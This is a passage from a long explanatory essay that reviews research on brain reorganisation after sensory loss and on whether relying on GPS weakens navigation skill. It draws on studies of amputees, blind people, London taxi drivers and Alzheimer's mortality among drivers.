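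Makin and Krakauer find the recovery of sight even more telling. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children who were born with them, some as old as 12. The children could see something immediately, and visual illusions fooled them as they fool other people. This would be surprising if hearing and touch had permanently taken over their visual cortex.

#### How maps mislead

Much of the evidence for reorganisation comes from mapping which parts of the brain respond to which parts of the body. In touch cortex, the areas for neighbouring fingers are next to each other, and the hand's area is next to the face's. After the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated a monkey's finger, the areas for the neighbouring fingers seemed to expand into the missing finger's area. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* reports that researchers at first thought such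 expansion could not exceed about two millimetres. Then Pons and colleagues studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm and found that the arm's entire former area, 10 to 14 millimetres wide, responded to touch on the face.

Researchers usually draw these maps by a winner-takes-all rule, colouring each spot according to the body part that excites it most. An election map likewise colours each district according to the winning party. If that party withdraws from the next election, the district changes colour even if everyone else votes as before, because the first map didn't show the runner-up's votes.

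In a 2022 experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, Wesselink and colleagues used a high-resolution scanner to map the brain areas that respond to each finger. They then numbed people's index fingers and mapped the other fingers again. The thumb and middle finger appeared to have invaded the index finger's area. But the researchers got a statistically identical map when they went back to the first scan, made before the numbing, and left the index finger out of the analysis, so the apparent invasion came from the method.

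This does not explain every change. In monkeys, touching the face does activate the former hand area after the arm loses feeling. But these responses disappear when researchers inactivate the hand's usual relay in the brainstem, and remain when they inactivate the face's own area of cortex. The signals therefore seem to reach the hand area by its old route, not through new connections across the cortex. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* points out that the responses are also much weaker than those in the face's own area. Nor does extra cortex seem to sharpen touch. In tests that Makin and Krakauer cite, people who had lost a finger did not feel more with the fingers on either side.

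Blind people's better sense of touch may come from practice rather than extra cortex. In a study by Grant and colleagues, blind people were initially better than sighted people at telling patterns apart by touch, but the two groups did not differ significantly after up to four days of training. Makin and Krakauer acknowledge that the study did not report a test of whether the sighted group had improved more. Another team tested three people born without eyes, whose touch was better than the sighted average but within the normal range. The maps of their fingers in the touch cortex were no more pronounced than those of sighted people.

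#### Mice with one whisker

Makin and Krakauer's clearest illustration is an experiment on mice by Zeiger and colleagues (2021). A mouse uses its whiskers to feel its surroundings, and its touch cortex contains a cluster of cells, called a barrel, for each main whisker. The researchers used a tiny stroke to destroy the barrel for one whisker, C1. On the traditional view, cells in the neighbouring barrels should switch from their own whiskers to C1 to make up for the loss.

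Zeiger and colleagues found no such switching. Some cells in the neighbouring barrels had already responded to C1 before the stroke. Afterwards, fewer of them did, and their responses were weaker. When the researchers let the mice recover on their own, the number of cells responding to C1 returned to normal, but the responses stayed weak. They then plucked all the other whiskers so that the mice had to rely on C1. The surviving cells now responded strongly, but the researchers found no sign that other cells had switched to C1.

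The mice therefore had some spare ability to sense C1, but the responses grew strong only when the mice needed it, not from the damage alone. Someone looking only at a brain map might still have concluded that the neighbouring area had gained the ability to sense a new whisker.

Monkeys recovering from small strokes provide another reason to distrust brain maps. Nudo and colleagues damaged part of the movement cortex that controls the hand. Monkeys that practised a task requiring nimble fingers regained their skill in three to four weeks, and the area controlling the hand expanded into neighbouring cortex. Others recovered without training in about two months, while their remaining hand area shrank. Both groups regained their skill, so the expansion cannot have been essential to recovery.

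### Before and after an amputation

Most studies of amputees compare them with people who have both arms, so they can't show how any one person's brain has changed. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) compares scans of the same people before and after surgery. Over seven years the team, which included Makin, recruited 18 people who were due to lose a hand or arm, but only three completed the study. Each had two scans before the operation and two in the six months after it. One was scanned again after a year and a half, and another after five years.

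In the scanner, the participants tapped each finger in turn and pursed their lips. After the amputation, all three could still feel the missing hand, so they moved its fingers as best they could. Muscles in what remained of the arm contracted, and the brain activity differed from when they only imagined moving, which shows that they were really trying to move.

The area for the hand stayed where it had been, and the area for the lips did not spread into it. The researchers also trained a computer program on scans from before the amputation to identify which finger a participant was moving, then tested it on scans taken as participants tried to move their missing fingers. At the last scans it was right 90%, 67% and 89% of the time for the three participants, all better than chance. The lowest score belonged to the person scanned after five years, who had also had poor control of the hand before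 losing it. In 26 other people, who had lost an arm or hand on average more than 23 years earlier, the areas for the hand and lips were in similar places.

This is strong evidence against a large takeover in adults, despite the small number of participants, but it doesn't rule out smaller changes. At their last scans, two of the three had somewhat less distinct patterns for individual fingers than before the operation, although the long gap between scans may account for this. All three also kept trying to move the missing hand, so its cortex was still active. Schone and colleagues suggest that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as commands to move, may preserve the map. But Makin and Krakauer mention earlier scans that found the usual hand pattern even in a few amputees who felt no phantom hand.

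### Language in the visual cortex

Makin and Krakauer's account works best when a brain area does a similar job with a different sense, as when deaf cats use a sound-locating area to locate things by sight. Language in the visual cortex is harder to explain this way, because understanding a sentence doesn't seem to have much in common with analysing an image. In *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex* (2011), Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues played blind people recordings of sentences and of speech running backwards. Visual areas on the left side of the brain responded more to the sentences in people blind from birth, but not in people who had gone blind later.

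Bedny has argued that cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning they can take on a wide range of unrelated functions. On this view, an area's function depends on the signals it receives as a child grows up. According to Neuroscience News' *The Plastic Brain*, Bedny, Rebecca Saxe and colleagues later found responses to language in the visual areas of 19 blind children aged 4 to 17. The responses were about as strong in the youngest as in the oldest, and learning Braille did not increase them. So years of reading practice can't be the cause, though practice at listening in the first few years of life could be.

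There is some evidence that the brain uses these responses. Sadato describes work by Amedi and colleagues in which blind people with more activity in primary visual cortex had better memory for words. When the researchers used stimulation to disrupt the back of the visual cortex, blind people, but not sighted people, made more mistakes in thinking of a verb to go with a noun, often choosing one with the wrong meaning. Makin and Krakauer reply that results from such complex tasks have too many other possible explanations to be decisive, and that the effects of the stimulation may have spread to language areas elsewhere.

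Age is a problem for their theory too. If everyone's visual cortex has the same hidden abilities and practice brings them out, people who lose their sight as adults and stay blind for decades should develop many of the same responses as people blind from early life, but often they don't. Jiang, Stecker and colleagues (2016), in *Early Blindness Results in Developmental Plasticity for Auditory Motion Processing*, found that a visual area for motion responded more strongly to moving sounds only in people who had lacked vision early in life. Makin and Krakauer accept that young brains respond more to training, but say that nobody can yet fully explain why.

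Research on babies supports parts of both views. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared which brain areas tended to be active together in scans of 475 infants, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. The infants' secondary visual areas were more closely linked with prefrontal cortex, which is involved in reasoning and other higher thought, than with the areas for hearing, touch and movement. Blind adults have the same pattern, while sighted adults have the reverse. Blindness may therefore preserve connections that babies already have, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. But the results also suggest that experience strongly influences what the visual areas connect with, which is closer to Bedny's position.

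*A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* takes a middle position, arguing that an area keeps its original function but can apply it to new material. For example, a part of the brain that analyses combinations of visual features can specialise in written words as children learn to read. Norman and colleagues' scans partly fit Makin and Krakauer's theory, which predicts the similar changes seen in blind and sighted trainees. But Makin and Krakauer's review held that responses to other senses were mostly confined to higher visual areas, and the trainees' primary visual cortex responded too.

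Makin and Krakauer seem to be right about touch maps in adults, where the case for reorganisation relied heavily on a misleading way of drawing the maps. The question of language in people blind from birth is still open. Part of the disagreement is about how different a function must be to count as new, and more scans won't settle that.

### Need, practice and limits

Both sides give similar advice about recovery. Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014), in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization and the parallel development*, defend the idea of reorganisation and connect it with constraint-induced therapy, which makes patients use a weakened limb instead of relying on the good one. The therapy grew out of research on monkeys that stopped using a forelimb after losing all feeling in it, then learned to use it again through training. Makin and Krakauer think therapists should stop trying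 to induce reorganisation and build on whatever connections remain, but they also recommend long and intensive training, similar to the treatment Zeiger's mice needed.

Both sides can therefore agree that people often get better at using their remaining senses and limbs when they need to and practise for a long time, and that starting young can help. A driver who has stopped planning routes is in a very different position, because her senses are intact and nothing forces her to practise anything else.

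People don't always recover a lost ability, even when they are young and need it. Most babies who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. Some learn to speak normally after damage to the left side of the brain, which usually handles most language processing, but they rely on matching areas on the right that also play some part in language in healthy people.

The gains from practice can also be narrow. The blind people in Norman and colleagues' echolocation course trained for at least 40 hours. Three months later, all of them reported that they could get around better, and 83% said they were more independent. But *No effect of 10-week training in click-based echolocation on auditory localization* (Thaler and Norman, 2021) found that the course had not made blind people any better at locating ordinary sounds.

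## What relying on GPS does to the ability to find one's way

Relying on GPS could harm a driver's ability to find her way in two ways. If she moves to a new city and follows her phone from the first day, she may never learn how its streets fit together, although she could still learn them by putting the phone away for a few months. Years of following directions might also have made her worse at learning places in general, so that even without the phone she would learn any new city more slowly than she once could. Researchers have better evidence that GPS keeps people from learning places than that it damages their ability to learn them.

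### Layouts and chains of turns

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, describe two strategies people use to find their way without a device. One is to learn where landmarks lie relative to one another. This strategy depends on the hippocampus and builds a cognitive map, a mental representation of the layout, which lets people work out detours and short cuts they have never taken. The other is to learn a chain of responses, such as turning left at the bakery and right at the church. This strategy depends on the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that also supports habits such as riding a bicycle. It lets people drive a familiar route with little thought, but it is not much help when a road on that route is closed.

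Damage to the hippocampus and associated areas impairs the first strategy and spares the second, while damage to the caudate nucleus and its associated areas does the reverse. In some experiments, damage to the hippocampal system even made it easier to learn a chain of responses, which suggests that the two systems compete. The two systems are harder to separate in ordinary travel. According to *The Complex Nature of Hippocampal-Striatal Interactions in Spatial Navigation*, the brain may shift between them during a single journey as the traveller moves from familiar junctions to ones that need more thought.

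Dahmani and Bohbot point out that "turn left in 500 metres" has the same form as a step in a chain of turns. They suggest that people who use GPS a lot may come to rely on chains of turns even without it, and that exercising this system so heavily may hinder the one used to learn a layout. But someone who has learned to turn left at the bakery is responding to something in the street, while a GPS user is responding to a voice and may find, without it, that she has learned neither the layout nor the turns.

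### Following instructions in a brain scanner

Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, scanned 24 people as they navigated films of Soho in London. The participants, who had little or no prior experience of the area, studied its streets from a training pack for a week and took a two-hour tour the day before the scan. In the scanner they watched ten films, shot at walking pace, of routes they had not walked. For five of the films they had to choose the best way at each junction, and they chose correctly about 80% of the time. For the other five, the researchers told them not to navigate and told them which button to press.

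When people chose the way themselves, activity at the back of the right hippocampus tended to rise as they entered a street with more connections than the last one, and to fall if it had fewer. Javadi and colleagues think this reflects people recalling the paths open to them. When the film took an unexpected turn and people had to plan again, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex increased with the number of options to consider. The researchers found neither pattern when people followed instructions.

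Popular accounts drew larger conclusions. Medical Xpress' *Satnavs 'switch off' parts of the brain* (2017) reported that using a satnav switches off the parts of the brain that would otherwise simulate different routes. The Washington Post's *Ditch the GPS. It's ruining your brain* contrasted participants who followed directions with those who "navigated without the device". But the experiment involved no device, only instructions to press a button, and participants were told not to think about the route in a way that a driver with a phone is free to. The same people also did both tasks in one session, and whatever following instructions switched off was available again when they had to choose the way themselves.

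The experiment supports the release premise, at least for a single trip, because following instructions seems to have spared people the work of planning. It was not designed to test how they used the spare capacity, or how ten years of guided driving affects the hippocampus.

### What people learn about a place

In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues sent three groups of people along six walking routes. One group used a GPS device, another used paper maps, and the third walked each route with an experimenter and then again without help. At each destination, people estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the shape of the route. Dahmani and Bohbot report that the GPS users did worse at both tasks than the third group. The comparison is not quite fair, since the third group had already walked every route once.

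The GPS users also walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups, so the device did not guide them well either. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers' explanations were that people were not used to the technology, that the screen was often too small to show both where they were and where they were going, and that the constantly updating display encouraged them to look down at it instead of around them. The first two problems matter less now that most people carry a large, familiar phone, but the third probably remains.

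People who follow directions from a navigation tool can learn less about their surroundings. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, review an experiment by Münzer and colleagues in which people given GPS directions through a virtual environment made fewer wrong turns than people using a map or a compass, but learned less about the layout. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding* reports an experiment comparing a tool that showed people their route with a paper map that didn't. Those with the tool simply followed the route and were poor at recognising scenes they had passed.

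The results are mixed. Miola and colleagues found six experiments that compared what people learned with GPS and with other methods. GPS users learned less in two of them and about the same in another two. In the remaining two they did better on at least one measure, but in one of these they could still use GPS during the test, and in the other they drew more paths on their maps without remembering more landmarks. People who follow turn-by-turn directions probably learn less about a place, but they learn something, and the size of the difference depends a good deal on the device and the test.

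Psychologists disagree about why. Gardony and colleagues blame divided attention, because the traveller has to keep looking between the street and the screen. Dahmani and Bohbot think that people mainly stop engaging with their surroundings because they have no decisions to make. The disagreement matters for the release premise, because GPS would free some of the traveller's attention if Dahmani and Bohbot are right, but would only move it to the screen if Gardony and colleagues are.

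There is a little evidence that GPS helps people drive better. In a study by Cochran and Dickerson, people made fewer driving errors when they followed GPS than when they followed printed directions. Reading directions at the wheel is demanding, however, so drivers who already knew the way might have done just as well without GPS. Designers may also be able to help GPS users learn their way around. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which directions that mentioned landmarks helped people learn an unfamiliar area.

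In all of these experiments, the places were new to the participants, so the results do not show how quickly the driver would forget a city she already knew well when she bought the phone.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

The best-known evidence that GPS damages navigational ability itself is Dahmani and Bohbot's study. They tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal, most of whom used GPS at least weekly. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions about past habits. They also asked how often people relied on GPS in various situations and how dependent on it they felt.

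Everyone then explored two virtual mazes without guidance. In the first, twelve paths led out from a central platform, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and pyramids. People saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and had to learn which path in each pair led to a hidden object. They could learn where that path lay in relation to the landmarks, or learn a response, such as going left on seeing the pyramids. To find out which they had learned, the researchers regrouped the paths into new pairs. If the correct path was now on the other side, people who had learned only to go left would choose the wrong one. The test had two rounds, each scored out of four, and the second also showed whether people had learned from their mistakes in the first.

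The second maze had eight paths. People first collected objects from the four that were open, then all eight were opened and they had to find the remaining objects. Later the researchers hid the landmarks behind a wall to see whether people relied on them. They also asked people to draw a map and explain how they had solved the task.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 repeated the tests. Dahmani and Bohbot had not planned this follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. The table gives the correlations between hours of GPS use and performance in both parts of the study. A correlation of zero means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect link. An asterisk marks the results that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as statistically significant.

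| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours between tests and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First maze: attempts needed to learn it | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| First maze: regrouped paths, round one | −0.22* | 0.05 |
| First maze: regrouped paths, round two | −0.08 | −0.68* |
| First maze: both rounds together | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Second maze: attempts needed to learn it | −0.12 | 0.16 |
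| Second maze: errors while learning | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Second maze: errors with landmarks hidden | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Second maze: map drawing | −0.22* | −0.52* |
| Second maze: use of the layout strategy | −0.20* | −0.27 |
| Second maze: landmarks used | −0.21* | −0.32* |
| Second maze: landmarks noticed | −0.26* | −0.57 |

The links in the full group are weak. A correlation of −0.2 means that GPS hours account for about 4% of the differences between people. Dahmani and Bohbot also used one-sided intervals because they had predicted the direction of the effect, which makes it easier for a weak link to count as significant. In an ordinary two-sided test on 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and no correlation in the first column is that large.

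The correlation of −0.68 is much larger and is the study's most striking result, but it comes from 13 people's changes on a test scored out of four. Its interval runs from −0.91, close to a perfect link, to −0.10, close to none. In round one of the same test, the correlation was practically zero. The full group showed the opposite pattern, with a link in round one and hardly any in round two. The results for map drawing and for the number of landmarks used are more persuasive because they appear in both columns.

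Dahmani and Bohbot report 55 correlations between navigation and GPS habits, including measures of reliance and dependence, and count 16 as significant. Chance alone would produce about three significant correlations. However, the measures overlap a great deal, so the 16 are not separate pieces of evidence. Heavy GPS users were generally no slower to learn the mazes.

Dahmani and Bohbot did not scan anyone's brain either. They inferred from earlier studies that heavy GPS users may rely less on the hippocampus, because those studies had linked the layout strategy with more activity and more grey matter there. They mention possible harm to the hippocampus only as something for other researchers to investigate. Their study therefore does not show that GPS shrinks the hippocampus. The better-known research on navigation and the size of the hippocampus concerns London taxi drivers.

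### Whether poor navigators use GPS more

Even a reliable link between GPS use and poor navigation could arise because people who get lost easily are more likely to use GPS. Dahmani and Bohbot reasoned that, if so, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction lower. People's ratings had almost no correlation with their lifetime hours of GPS use, so Dahmani and Bohbot concluded that GPS use probably came before the poor navigation.

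This argument works only if people's ratings reflect how well they navigate, and in this study they barely did. The ratings were not significantly related to any measure in the second maze. In the first, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then did worse on the regrouped paths. Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that such people may be overconfident. If so, we can't tell from the ratings whether the heavy GPS users had been poor navigators all along.

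The follow-up partly addresses this problem by accounting for how well each person had done three years earlier. But people whose spatial memory was getting worse for some other reason might have started using GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot again relied on the ratings to rule this out. The correlation between GPS hours and changes in people's ratings was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is too wide to rule out a strong correlation in either direction. They warn against "any strong conclusions" from so few people, but they also call the relationship "likely to be causal".

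Other studies provide more evidence that poor navigators turn to GPS. When Miola and colleagues combined the available research, they found that people who used GPS more tended to rate their sense of direction lower, with a correlation of −0.25. The lack of such a link in Montreal may therefore have been specific to the drivers studied there.

Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, measured separately how much people use GPS and how much they feel they need it. They had 61 students learn the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus by following set routes, then point towards the buildings and place them on a map. Students who felt more dependent on GPS did worse, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation was −0.23 for using turn-by-turn directions, which was not significant in so small a group, and about zero for checking traffic or looking over a route in advance.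 A feeling of dependence could result from lost skill, but one would also expect it in people who have always got lost.

Topete and colleagues think both explanations may be true at once. People who lack confidence use GPS more, so they practise less, which gives them further reason to use it. Their survey of 249 students also suggests that most people don't follow GPS everywhere. Students reported using it less the better they knew a place, and they used it most often for travel times and traffic, which a cognitive map can't provide.

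### Larger studies

Miola and colleagues' review covers 23 studies, 18 of which had enough data to combine. Greater GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the surroundings, with a correlation of −0.18. This figure combines the two kinds of loss because it pools experiments on what people learn during one guided walk with surveys that compare heavy and light users.

For wayfinding, which means reaching places efficiently, the correlation was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. This does not show that GPS leaves the skill intact, because eight of the nine experiments on wayfinding measured it while people were using GPS. Miola and colleagues note that little research has examined how people find their way afterwards without the device.

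The ninth experiment is closer to what is needed. Fajnerová and colleagues had people use glasses with built-in GPS directions for about three hours a week over three months, and tested them before and after. They found no effect on people's ability to find their way or judge directions. However, three months is short compared with years of driving, and Miola and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias.

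They rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Few of the experiments reported how reliable their tests were, and none said whether participants or researchers knew who was in which group. Even the low-risk ratings need to be treated with care, because Dahmani and Bohbot's study received one although its follow-up had only 13 people. The checklist used for the ratings comes from health research and evidently gives little weight to a follow-up that small.

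A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no link between relying on GPS and the ability to find one's way. Yavuz and colleagues tested about 820 people in the United States with Sea Hero Quest, a phone game in which performance predicts how well people find their way in real cities. Players study a map, close it, then steer a boat to a series of checkpoints in order. To measure reliance on GPS, they used nearly the same questions as Dahmani and Bohbot. People who relied on GPS more did not take longer routes, whereas people who played more video games took shorter ones. Yavuz and colleagues also mention a slight tendency for reliance to matter more among women, but report it as significant in one place and not in another.

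The participants were 26 years old on average, so many had probably learned to drive with GPS available, like the driver's daughter. If relying on it badly stunted people's ability to navigate, a study this large should have shown some sign of it. But the game tests how well people remember a map, and the levels Yavuz and colleagues used have few landmarks. The Montreal mazes tested how well people learn from landmarks as they move around, which may be the ability that GPS users neglect. Both studies also depend on people's own estimates of how much they use GPS.

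In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) report a result that goes against their own review. They showed 200 people a video of a virtual city and asked them to draw a map of it. Those who more often used GPS to find their way felt more dependent on it but drew better maps. This is hard to explain if GPS use simply weakens the ability to learn a layout.

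Morrissey and colleagues surveyed 895 British drivers who had learned to navigate long before GPS. The drivers, whose average age was 71, also took online tests of orientation and memory. Those who used GPS more often rated their orientation as worse, but they did no worse on the tests. Morrissey and colleagues suggest that older people's abilities may have formed before GPS became common. If so, we can learn little from these results about people who grew up with GPS. They also think that people decide how much to use GPS based on their confidence in navigating rather than their ability.

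In the same study, drivers who did poorly on one of the orientation tests drove about 6,400 miles a year if they had GPS and about 5,000 if they didn't. Morrissey and colleagues conclude that GPS helps such people stay mobile. People who drive a lot have more reason to use GPS, so GPS may not account for the whole difference. But for an older person who would otherwise stay at home for fear of getting lost, being able to go out is probably worth a weaker sense of direction.

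Long-term GPS use may well make people somewhat worse at learning new places, but nobody has convincingly shown that it does. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to drive with or without GPS for a year or more, then test them all without it.

### Inuit navigation

If the driver's phone dies in the city, she can read the street signs or ask someone. The Inuit hunters mentioned earlier are in more danger. Dahmani and Bohbot, drawing on a 2005 study by Aporta and Higgs, explain that the Inuit traditionally find their way by winds, snowdrift patterns and the sky. In parts of northern Canada, the most direct route shown by GPS is rarely the best one, because it doesn't take safety into account. People who have relied too heavily on the device can die if it breaks down.

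The premise that people won't later need their own knowledge of a place is clearly false here. A hunter may have to find the way home without the device, or recognise that the route on its screen leads somewhere dangerous. He could fail at either even if his ability to learn places were intact. An intelligent newcomer with an excellent sense of direction would be in the same danger, because he hasn't yet learned this land and can't learn it in a storm.

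## Whether a disused skill leaves brain capacity for something else

A driver who follows her phone's directions saves the effort of planning a route. People who argue from brain plasticity suggest a more lasting benefit, which is that once she loses the skill, the part of her brain that supported it will take on other work, as the visual cortex seems to in blind people. For that to happen, the skill must have been using capacity that another ability could use, and that ability must take over the capacity when the skill fades. The best place to look for such competition is in people who know a city in far more detail than others need to.

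### London taxi drivers

To get a licence, London taxi drivers must learn some 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, along with thousands of places of interest, and plan routes among them from memory. Learning all this, known as the Knowledge, usually takes three or four years. In 2000 the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and colleagues scanned a small group of drivers and compared them with people who did not drive taxis. *London taxi drivers* (Griesbauer, Manley and colleagues, 2021) explains that the drivers had more grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, at the back of the hippocampus and less at the front. The longer someone had driven a taxi, the stronger this pattern was. Maguire found no sign that the hippocampus as a whole was bigger, although most people remember the result that way, and Harvard Magazine's *Why Taxi Drivers Don’t Die of Alzheimer’s*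 (2025) describes the drivers' hippocampi as unusually large.

Years of driving in London traffic might affect the brain whether or not the driver plans the route. In *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006), Maguire, Woollett and Spiers therefore compared taxi drivers with bus drivers, who had similar driving experience and stress levels but followed set routes. The taxi drivers again had more grey matter towards the back of the hippocampus and less at the front, and this pattern grew stronger with experience only in taxi drivers. Knowing a great many facts, as doctors do, doesn't seem to have the same effect. Griesbauer and colleagues report no relation between doctors' hippocampi and their years of experience.

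People with unusual hippocampi might also be more likely to become taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire tested this in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (2011). They scanned 79 male trainees before they had learned much, along with 31 other men, and found no differences between the groups' brains or memories. Three or four years later, they rescanned 39 trainees who had qualified and 20 who had not. The back of the hippocampus had grown in the 39 who had qualified. The scans showed no change in the other 20 or in the 31 men who had never trained.

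The trainees who failed probably tell us more about ordinary drivers than those who qualified. They trained for about as many months, but for only 17 hours a week rather than 35. By the end, they were better than the untrained men at judging which London landmarks were closest together, so they had learned a good deal about the city without any brain growth that the scans could detect.

It isn't clear that good navigators in the general population have larger hippocampi. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* describes two studies that found no link, an early one and one of 90 people, while Griesbauer and colleagues list several that did. If learning her city caused no visible change in the driver's hippocampus, there is little reason to expect forgetting it to free much tissue.

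### What the taxi drivers got worse at

The taxi drivers' knowledge does seem to have weakened their ability to learn some other things. Maguire, Woollett and Spiers found that they were worse than bus drivers at learning new visual and spatial information. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), Woollett and Maguire gave a much longer set of tests to 20 taxi drivers and 20 other men of similar age and IQ. The table gives the average scores on six of the tests on which the groups differed.

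| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising London landmarks (out of 48) | 41.1 | 37.6 |
| Judging which of two landmarks is nearer to a third (out of 10) | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Redrawing a complicated figure after half an hour (out of 36) | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| Attempts needed to learn where 16 objects go on a board | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Objects placed correctly half an hour later (out of 16) | 9.4 | 10.9 |
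| Recalling pairs of words straight away (standardised score) | 10.9 | 12.8 |

The taxi drivers were about as good as the other men at remembering faces, stories and lists of words. They were worse at linking one new thing with another, especially when they had to picture it. Woollett and Maguire suggest that so much stored knowledge may have pushed the hippocampus close to its limits.

Their later study of trainees supports this. Before training, the men who qualified could redraw a complicated figure as well as anyone, but afterwards they did it worse than the untrained men. Those who failed to qualify were not significantly worse. Dance, in *Cognitive Training*, quotes Maguire as saying that "there is a bit of a price to pay for the expertise".

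The two studies don't fully match, however. The newly qualified drivers struggled with one of the two figures that Woollett and Maguire had used in 2009, but the experienced drivers had not done significantly worse on that figure. Woollett and Maguire explained this by saying that people can memorise the figure in words, which the later result makes less convincing. The experienced drivers had scored three points lower on it, so perhaps 20 men were too few to establish the difference.

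It is also unclear whether the drivers' memory suffered because they had less grey matter at the front of the hippocampus. Among the 20 taxi drivers, those with less grey matter there did no worse on the tests. The trainees' memory got worse although the front of the hippocampus had not shrunk. Woollett and Maguire think it might shrink later.

Expertise can also make learning easier. According to *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, London taxi drivers were better than other people at learning their way around an unfamiliar town, but had more trouble with a new district that they had to fit into the London they already knew. Their skill at navigation seems to have helped them learn the town, which would be surprising if every skill used up part of a fixed capacity. Someone who loses that skill may therefore find related things harder to learn.

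### Skills that people give up

The closest evidence on whether people regain anything when they stop using a skill comes from retired taxi drivers. Woollett, Spiers and Maguire compared a small number of them with other drivers in 2009. Woollett and Maguire report that the retired drivers showed the opposite pattern to working drivers, in both the hippocampus and memory. That means they had less grey matter at the back of the hippocampus and more at the front, and were better at redrawing the complicated figure. Woollett (2010), in *Plasticity in the Human Hippocampus*, calls this "preliminary evidence of reverse plasticity".

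This is the best evidence for redeployment in any of the taxi-driver studies, but it is weak. The researchers compared different people instead of scanning the same drivers before and after retirement, so the groups may have differed all along. The retired drivers also seem only to have regained an ordinary ability that they had lost through training. Woollett and Maguire describe the change with the word "normalized". The driver with the phone probably never lost that ability. At best, she knows her city about as well as the trainees who failed, and they had no clear memory loss.

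Woollett also describes an experiment in which young adults learned to juggle over three months. Grey matter increased in two areas of cortex, one of which responds to movement. Three months after they stopped training, the increase had disappeared. This fits The Humanist's comparison of the brain to muscles better than Eagleman's remark that no land lies fallow. If practice adds tissue and disuse removes it, a lost skill leaves no empty space for another skill.

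Brain scans can't settle this, because they measure volume and not what the cells are doing. Woollett and Maguire say the growth in taxi drivers' brains could come from new nerve cells, new connections or changes in the cells that support them. Connections once used for juggling might switch to another task without a visible change in volume, but researchers would have to show that this happens and that it improves performance on the other task.

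### An arm in a cast

Newbold and colleagues tested disuse more directly in 2020 by putting the dominant arm of three adults in a cast for two weeks. They scanned each person's brain every day for several weeks before, during and after the casting. The participants lost strength and fine control in the arm. Within two days, activity in the brain areas that control the arm had started to become less synchronized with activity in the rest of the movement system. This change increased while the cast was on and reversed after it came off.

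Large pulses of activity began to pass through the brain areas for the unused arm, even though the arm was still. WashU's *Previously undetected brain pulses may help circuits survive disuse, injury* (2020) quotes Newbold's interpretation that when people don't move, their "neurons seem to protect the brain from completely disengaging". If so, the brain was keeping those areas ready for the arm to be used again.

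*Brain activity is not only for thinking* suggests instead that the pulses may be a sign that the areas had become unusually ready to change. That would make it easier for them to take on another function, but it would not mean that they had done so. The review notes that the changes affected the circuits for the arm but not those for the leg and face. A follow-up, *Disuse-driven plasticity in the human thalamus and putamen*, found that the arm area's links with two structures deep in the brain had also changed.

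The disused areas became more closely linked with a network involved in controlling action. Newbold and colleagues traced this closer link to the pulses, which appeared in both the disused areas and the network, so it doesn't necessarily mean the areas had taken on new work. Two weeks may also be too short for another function to take over. Still, the experiment shows that the brain can respond very quickly to disuse without putting the disused areas to another useful purpose.

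### Deaths from Alzheimer's disease

If navigating keeps the hippocampus healthy, people who stop doing it may lose that benefit without freeing brain capacity for anything else. Alzheimer's disease damages the hippocampus early, so Patel, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Alzheimer’s disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers*, examined whether people who navigated for a living were less likely to die of the disease. They used almost nine million American death certificates from 2020 to 2022, which recorded the job each person had done for most of their working life.

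| Occupation | Average age at death | Deaths from Alzheimer's | Deaths from Alzheimer's, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance drivers | 64 | 0.74% | 0.91% |
| Taxi drivers | 68 | 1.03% | 1.03% |
| Bus drivers | 74 | 3.11% | 1.65% |
| Ship captains | 73 | 2.79% | 2.12% |
| Aircraft pilots | 78 | 4.57% | 2.34% |
| Everyone | 74 | 3.88% | 1.69% |

The figures in the last column are adjusted for age at death, sex, race and education, and can only be compared with one another. Of 443 occupations, ambulance drivers and taxi drivers had the two lowest adjusted figures. Bus drivers, captains and pilots, who mostly follow planned routes, did not have similarly low figures. Taxi and ambulance drivers did not have unusually low death rates from vascular dementia, which does not centre on the hippocampus.

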